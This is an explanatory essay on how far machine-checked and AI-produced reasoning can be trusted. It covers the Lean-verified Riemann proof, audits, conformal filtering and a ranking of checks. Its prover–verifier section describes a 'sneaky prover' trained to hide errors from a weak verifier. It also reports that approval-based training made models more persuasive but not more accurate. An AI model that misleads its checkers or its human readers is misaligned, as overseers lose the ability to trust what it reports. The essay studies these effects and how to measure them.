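In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour proof meant changing what "proof" means. He held that a proof must be convincing, that it must be possible to formalise, and that it must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. No mathematician had surveyed the four-colour proof. Tymoczko compared the computer used in the proof to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose results had always held up when others could follow them, so that the Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. People have better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians had for trusting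 Simon, but those grounds are empirical, since they concern how engineers built the machine and how well it has worked. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to know that it is one, but that a proof does not have to be surveyable to be one. On this view, computers change how mathematicians check proofs but not what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that a long calculation by hand also rests on the empirical assumption that the person made no mistakes. Edward Swart added that computers, unlike people, do not get tired.

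The theorem's history supports Swart. An earlier "proof", from 1879, was short enough for any mathematician to survey, yet it stood for 11 years before anyone showed that it was wrong (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt found an error in a part of Appel and Haken's work that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken published a correction in 1989.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. Checking the proof no longer required trusting special-purpose programs, but people still could not survey it. It also did not answer another early complaint, described in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), that the argument seemed to lack structure and elegance. Someone who checked every case could still have little idea why four colours are enough.

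### Reliable but opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys generalised the problem to computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if people, by their nature, could not know all of this.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied in 2018 that such a process can still justify belief. They built on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. For example, a person with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek listed four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: formal and experimental tests of the program, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

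The Riemann proof is a good test of both views because it existed as code before anyone had written it out for people. Reading the original code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years. The shortened version would take under a month at the same speed, although reading a line is not the same as understanding it. How opaque a proof is therefore depends partly on which version people have.

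All four of Durán and Formanek's sources of reliability support the Riemann proof. Researchers had tested the kernels and proved two of them correct, several checkers agreed, Lean had a long record that included some bugs, and experts had vetted the statement. The case for trusting the proof is also stronger than for a typical simulation. A weather model that is right 90% of the time may still be wrong today. The kernels checked this particular proof, so nobody needs to know how often Claude's proofs are right in order to trust it.

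Humphreys's point still describes what people lack. They have strong grounds for believing the hypothesis is true, but most of the reasons why it is true are in a text they have not absorbed. However, a proof that people can read may be less reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which a person had written for people to read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

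### Explaining the Riemann proof

Alpöge released the code with a four-page note that does not contain the proof. He wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it inappropriate to post a huge, unreadable document (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). He had mentioned a version of more than 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

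The note does explain where the idea came from. In a related setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers, Sergei Stepanov had found a proof using a function with repeated zeros at the points he wanted to count. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Specialists could start from this explanation, but it is far from an argument they could check.

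Four days after the release, The Register quoted Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett (2026) repeats the remark in *After the heroes*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

The first expositions are far from complete. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation and acknowledges that one essential bound is missing. Both texts usefully show where the difficulty lies, which is hard to see in millions of lines that all look equally important.

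Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. The solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI companies produce solutions faster than people can digest them, solving problems will work against understanding.

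Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He sees verified machine proofs as another tool for mathematicians, because they routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan accepts that understanding is the goal but objects that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability in support of science.

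These positions conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who needs a true theorem can rely on the certificate, while a number theorist who wants to prove the next theorem may need the idea behind the proof. To help the second group, Tao, quoted by McBurnett, proposes that mathematicians give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

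### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train models to write reasoning that people find easier to follow. The best-known attempt is the prover–verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, building on an earlier idea by Anil and colleagues. They used school word problems with known answers and repeated two stages:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
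2. They trained larger models to convince it. A helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it accepted.

Suppose the sneaky prover learns to hide an error such as "24 × 6 = 134" in a long sentence. In the next round, the verifier learns to give solutions with such sentences lower scores, so training rewards the helpful prover for putting each calculation where a weak reader can check it.

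Kirchner and colleagues then had people judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. For comparison, the researchers trained another model only to get right answers. Its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as before the training.

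The helpful prover's solutions were easier to follow, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained for right answers alone. The researchers called this loss a legibility tax. The game also requires problems with known answers, because those answers determine which prover is rewarded, and school problems are very different from research problems. The same method also produced a sneaky prover that was better at misleading people, which is a reason for caution.

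Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this by training a translator model to keep the solver's answer and make the solution checkable. This should avoid the loss of accuracy, but the reader sees a new argument for the answer rather than a record of how the solver found it. A reader can use that argument to check a proof, but not to find out what influenced a medical recommendation.

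There is some evidence that models and people benefit from different kinds of text. Bhambri and colleagues (2025) trained small models on several kinds of reasoning trace and asked 100 people how easy each kind was to follow. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces improved the models' answers the most, but the participants rated them the least interpretable.

### Does reading the reasoning help people catch errors?

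Explanations may help people detect more of an AI's errors, or they may simply make people trust the AI more. People's overall accuracy in judging its answers does not distinguish these effects. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without explanations, people accept 56 of the right answers and reject 12 of the wrong ones, so they judge 68 correctly. With explanations, they accept 68 of the right answers and reject 8 of the wrong ones, so they judge 76 correctly even though they catch fewer errors.

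Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI's advice on the tone of reviews and on questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models increased people's confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

Training on human approval can make this worse. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards based on people's judgments, then had people spend 3 to 10 minutes checking each answer. The training made the models more persuasive but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

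Explanations help when checking them takes less work than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested a wrong route. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice in hard mazes, where following a marked route is much quicker than finding one, but made no difference in easy mazes. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed the wider evidence and argued that explanations rarely help a person working with an AI outperform either one alone, because most do not let people verify the answer.

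The way reasoning is presented also affects how well people can check it. Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find errors in models' reasoning. People detected 73.5% of the errors in ordinary text and 85.6% when the same kind of reasoning appeared as an interactive graph with links between the steps. The graph let people trace each number to its source without having to search for it.

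People are much worse at judging how the model worked. Levy and colleagues (2025) asked people which earlier step in a trace had influenced a later one, and determined the right answer by experimenting on the model. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading a trace can therefore help someone find an arithmetic error, but is a poor way to judge whether the trace is faithful.

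### What understanding adds

A person who knows the subject may notice a wrong premise that a mechanical check cannot detect. In the kidney-stone example, a surgeon might ask about frail patients, whom the causal graph does not account for.

Understanding also helps people see what an argument depends on. The Davenport-Heilbronn function has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros lie off the line that would contain all of zeta's nontrivial zeros if the Riemann hypothesis is true. An argument for the hypothesis that used only this symmetry would also apply to the Davenport-Heilbronn function, so it must be wrong. A specialist can reject such an argument before finding the faulty line. With a correct proof, the same comparison shows which property of zeta the proof depends on.

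A specialist can rightly suspect that a proof contains a mistake without knowing where it is, and formalising the proof can then locate it. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a proof about magic squares to a journal. From experience with similar attempts, the reviewer thought it very probably contained a subtle mistake, but did not look for it and advised Fukui to formalise the proof in Lean. In doing so, Fukui had to state one claim separately and realised that he had never proved it.

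Using a theorem takes less understanding than extending its proof. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on sums of powers of primes, assumes a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's code also proves. Anyone who accepts the code can drop this assumption and leave the rest of the result unchanged, although the paper has kept the assumption for now. Alpöge expects his method to settle a still more general version of the hypothesis, but the kernels checked only the theorems in the code. To judge whether he is right, somebody has to work out which steps of the proof would still hold for the wider class of functions and which would need a new idea.

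## How much confidence does checked reasoning justify?

When several kernels accepted the Riemann proof, they gave mathematicians excellent grounds for believing the theorem. They gave much weaker grounds for expecting Claude's next proof to be right, because they had tested one file and not the model that helped to write it. People use checks to support three different claims:

- This conclusion is right.
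- This reasoning is right.
- This system will reason well on new problems.

Suppose a model tells a warehouse manager that 96 bulbs work. Testing every bulb would confirm the conclusion, but it would not reveal an error such as "24 × 6 = 134" in the model's trace. Checking the trace line by line tests the reasoning, and if the reasoning is sound, the conclusion is confirmed too. Neither check is strong evidence that the model will answer next week's question correctly. For that, the manager needs the model's record on a random sample of similar questions and a reason to think next week's will resemble them. A sound trace is also better evidence about the system if it is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model actually reached its answer. A model that wrote good steps but recalled the answer from memory may not have the next answer memorized.

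The manager can do without the claim about the system if every answer first has to pass a checker as reliable as Lean's kernel.

### What an acceptance is worth

Most checkers make many more mistakes than Lean's kernel. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct reasoning chains and 20% of incorrect ones. If 900 out of 1,000 chains are correct, it accepts 855 correct chains and 20 incorrect ones, so about 98% of the accepted chains are correct. If only 500 are correct, it accepts 475 correct chains and 100 incorrect ones, and that share falls to about 83%.

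| Chains right before the check | Accepted chains that are right | Rejected chains that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 36% |
| 50% | 83% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.7% |

In every row, the checker accepts 95% of right chains and 20% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a chain is right by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so the resulting odds depend on the odds before checking. Reducing false acceptances is the best way to improve this checker. Accepting every right chain would raise the factor only to 5, while accepting 10% of wrong chains instead of 20% would double it to 9.5.

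Language models that judge difficult proofs can have much lower factors. Based on the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured, GPT-5.5 has a factor of about 3, so if half of the proofs it judged were valid, 75% of those it accepted would be valid. For Claude Opus 4.8, 61% of accepted proofs would be valid.

An accepted chain can deserve less confidence on harder problems, because the model gets fewer chains right and the checker misses more errors. If the share of right chains falls from 90% to 50% and the share of wrong chains that the checker accepts rises from 20% to 40%, an accepted chain is right only about 70% of the time. A developer who measured both rates on easy problems would expect 98%.

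### Picking the best of many attempts

Those calculations assume one attempt per problem, but developers often let a model try many times and keep an attempt that passes. Suppose the model always reasons correctly on half of the problems and always incorrectly on the other half. With one attempt at each problem, 83% of accepted chains are right. With 16 attempts, at least one will almost certainly pass on each problem the model can solve. On each of the others, the checker has only about a 3% chance (0.8¹⁶) of rejecting all 16 attempts, so a wrong chain passes 97% of the time. Only about 51% of the accepted answers are then right, compared with 50% without any checking.

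This assumes that the checker's errors are independent across attempts. If it accepted every wrong answer to a fifth of the hard problems and no wrong answers to the rest, retrying would not lead it to accept wrong answers to more problems.

Choosing the highest-scoring chain can also become less reliable as the number of chains grows. Suppose right chains score about 0.9 and most wrong ones score much less, but one wrong chain in 50 has a feature that the checker overrates and scores 0.99. Given one right and one wrong chain, the checker picks the right one 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. Given 50 of each, it picks a wrong one if any of the wrong chains has the overrated feature, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

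Some AI systems that do scientific research select their own papers in this way. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of such systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that if a system keeps the drafts its automated reviewer scores highest, the reviewer's biases become the system's goal. The drafts may then sound more confident, or become more conventional in structure, without becoming more correct. Of the 24 runnable systems in the survey, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without such records, a reader cannot easily tell whether a result came from the only attempt or was the best of hundreds.

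A developer can regain some confidence by giving the selected chain to a second checker that took no part in selecting it. In the example with 16 attempts, a second checker with the same error rates would bring the share of right answers back up to 83%, if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Two independent checkers with these error rates would both accept about 90% of right chains and only 4% of wrong ones. If half of all chains were right, 96% of those that passed both checkers would be right. If the two checkers always gave the same verdict, the figure would be 83%, the same as with one checker.

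Real pairs of checkers fall in between. Suppose the second checker accepts 95% of the right chains that passed the first, but also 80% of the wrong ones. The figure is then 85%, barely better than with one checker. The second checker may still accept only 20% of all wrong chains, so its general test results would not reveal the problem. A developer has to measure how often it accepts the chains that the first checker wrongly accepted.

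Repeating a check with the same model has a similar limit. If half the proofs were valid, the eight repeated checks Kong and colleagues tried would raise the valid share of accepted proofs from 78% to only 84%. A different kind of check is more likely to help. For example, persuasive writing that might mislead two language models doesn't affect a calculator that redoes the arithmetic.

### Auditing a random sample

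All these calculations need measured error rates. In an audit, experts estimate a system's error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of its chains. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller for any higher rate. The audit therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

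If an audit of n reasoning chains finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. An audit of 300 chains with no errors therefore gives a limit of about 1%, and a single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 chains with no errors. The 95% describes how often the method gives a true limit over many audits. It is not the probability that the audited system's error rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what people knew about the system beforehand.

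The experts must also recognise the errors. If they notice only half of them, a clean audit of 300 chains puts the true error rate below about 2%. Selective reporting can mislead here too. If a developer audits 20 versions of a system, each with a true error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one audit will be clean.

An audit measures the average error rate across the sampled problems. Suppose a model gets 20% of tax questions wrong and everything else right, and tax makes up 4% of its work. Its overall error rate is 0.8%, and an audit of 300 chains would find no errors about 9% of the time. A tax adviser who started using the model could not rely on the 1% limit on the error rate, because all her questions would be about tax, where the model is wrong 20% of the time. The limit also stops applying when the developer changes the model, since the audited chains came from the old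 one.

### Removing doubtful claims

An audit estimates how often a system makes mistakes but does not remove them. Conformal methods delete the most doubtful claims from each answer so that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is correct. The method Mohri and Hashimoto introduced for language models in 2024 splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score based on how often it appears in other answers to the same question, and deletes those that score below a cut-off.

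The cut-off comes from answers that people have already marked. Suppose they have marked every claim in 99 answers, and the target is that 90% of filtered answers should contain no errors. For each of the 99, a program finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every wrong claim. It sorts these cut-offs and uses the 90th. If a new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th is therefore 90%. With n marked answers and a target error rate of α, the general result is

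1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the program must then delete more claims to meet the target. The upper limit shows that the program does not overshoot the target by much.

Treating claims as separate works for a biography but not for a chain of reasoning, because a step may depend on an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model finding p + q from points on a straight line. The model calculates that the slope is −3/2 and also −9/(p − 2), then sets "these" equal. Later it gets q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. The older method removes this mistake but also the second expression for the slope, so the reader cannot tell what "these" refers to.

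Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require each remaining claim to follow from the earlier ones, the question and accepted background knowledge. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model splits the solution into claims and draws a graph showing which claims depend on which.
2. Each claim gets a risk score, which is higher if the claim appears in fewer of five alternative solutions.
3. For every possible cut-off, a program removes the claims that are too risky, and then any claim that has lost one it depends on.
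4. Solutions marked by people determine which cut-off meets the target.

On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard while keeping close to 80% of the claims. At 85% correctness, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The older method missed its targets by the same standard.

The guarantee covers only the claims that remain after filtering, so an output with no claims would also satisfy it. With the target at 90%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer. Incomplete solutions can still be a useful starting point. When the model filled in the gaps, its error rate was about 11%, compared with 28% when it first solved the problems and 17% when it filled in solutions filtered by the older method.

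The statistical assumption is exchangeability, which means roughly that the new problem could have been any of the marked ones. The 90% is an average, which the method could reach by being right on 98% of the easier three quarters of problems and 66% of the hardest quarter. "Correct" means judged correct by the people who did the marking.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies between claims, which may not be available. This is only partly right, because the theorem's lower limit holds even with a bad graph, provided that people mark the filtered solutions themselves. Rubin-Toles and colleagues mostly used marking that took less work but does assume a good graph. When they compared the results with people's direct judgments on the mathematics problems, the method met its targets. A second dataset of word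 problems had no such judgments, and there the method missed some targets, possibly because of faulty graphs. The model that drew the graphs also did poorly on long solutions, which most need filtering.

### Being right every time

A guarantee that covers only similar problems is not enough if the system will face different ones. A system that reasons well should at least still solve a problem after small changes that don't affect its logic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

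The questions in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, so it fails if even one of its 16 answers is wrong (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

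The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, and they could solve every family on at least some attempts. Yet on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

Faisal reports that Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent and evenly spread, it would give 16 right answers in a row only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the time. Since it passed 92.4% of the families, its errors must be concentrated in a few of them. Errors concentrated in a particular kind of question are easier for users to avoid than errors that could occur anywhere. Across the models, mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the most common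 kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam is harder than a random selection of easy questions, and these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but their average on a single try was 90.8%, lower than the best models' scores. The exam grades only the answers, so a model could pass with bad reasoning.

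Consistency checks are especially attractive when nobody knows the right answers. If a model answers 96 to the bulb question and 89 to a reworded version, at least one answer is wrong. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions in two wordings each, and 10 pairs of answers disagree. At least 10 of the 200 answers (5%) must then be wrong. But the check sets no upper limit on the number of errors, because the other 90 pairs could agree on wrong answers. A model that always confuses a medical test's 90% detection rate with the probability of illness will answer 90% however the question is worded. *Humanity's First Exam* does not have this weakness because its questions have known answers.

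Variants with different right answers are a stronger test. If the question has 25 boxes of bulbs instead of 24, the number of working bulbs is 100 instead of 96, so a model that had memorised 96 would get it wrong. Passing these variants still doesn't show that a model can handle a kind of step that none of them includes. To test that, developers can hold back whole types of problem until the system is finished. Kelly and colleagues take a smaller precaution by keeping about 80% of their questions private, so that other developers can't train on them.

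### Ranking the checks

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers by whether passing means the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. The last column of the table gives one way a false claim could still pass.

| Tier | Kind of check | How a false claim could pass |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | The formal statement does not match the informal claim |
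| II | Running code on tests, or predictions on new data | A wrong method happens to give the right output |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | The instruments do not measure what went wrong |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | The source is real but does not support the conclusion |
| V | Learned checker, such as a process reward model | High scores reflect something other than correctness |
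| VI | Human expert | The expert sees only the finished product |
| VII | Agreement between AI agents | The agents share the same mistake |
| VIII | A model's own judgment | The model favours its own style or longer answers |

Human experts rank low because an AI system can influence them and they often see too little of its work. The survey cites an experiment in which people guided a coding agent but saw only what its programs displayed. The agent did not fully complete any task. Once the people could see the code, the work began to converge on a solution again.

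The ranking is a good guide to what kind of check to look for, but it doesn't rank checks by error rate. A program tested on three inputs may contain an error that a careful expert would find by reading it. A proof assistant can also be led into accepting a wrong proof, as the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture showed, so Ding and colleagues go too far in writing that it cannot. Comparing two particular checkers still requires measuring how often each accepts right and wrong chains of reasoning.

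Much of the AI research in the survey relies on tiers V to VIII. Nine of the systems ran the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising ideas by themselves. Physical experiments had validated the cycle in only one of these, a materials-science system called CAMEO, which predates today's language models.

Ding and colleagues stress that the tiers apply to individual claims, not whole systems. If an AI chooses where to point a telescope, the observation will show whether the choice was good, but nothing in that process tests the AI's interpretation of the resulting spectrum. Similarly, a program can find an equation that passes a tier II check by predicting new data well, but other equations may fit equally well, so the check does not show that this one is the true physical law. A proof assistant can check a theorem while only a language model has checked the translation.

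In each case, the well-checked claim can make the other claims look better supported than they are. In the kidney-stone example, a verified adjustment formula could make readers too confident in an incomplete causal graph.
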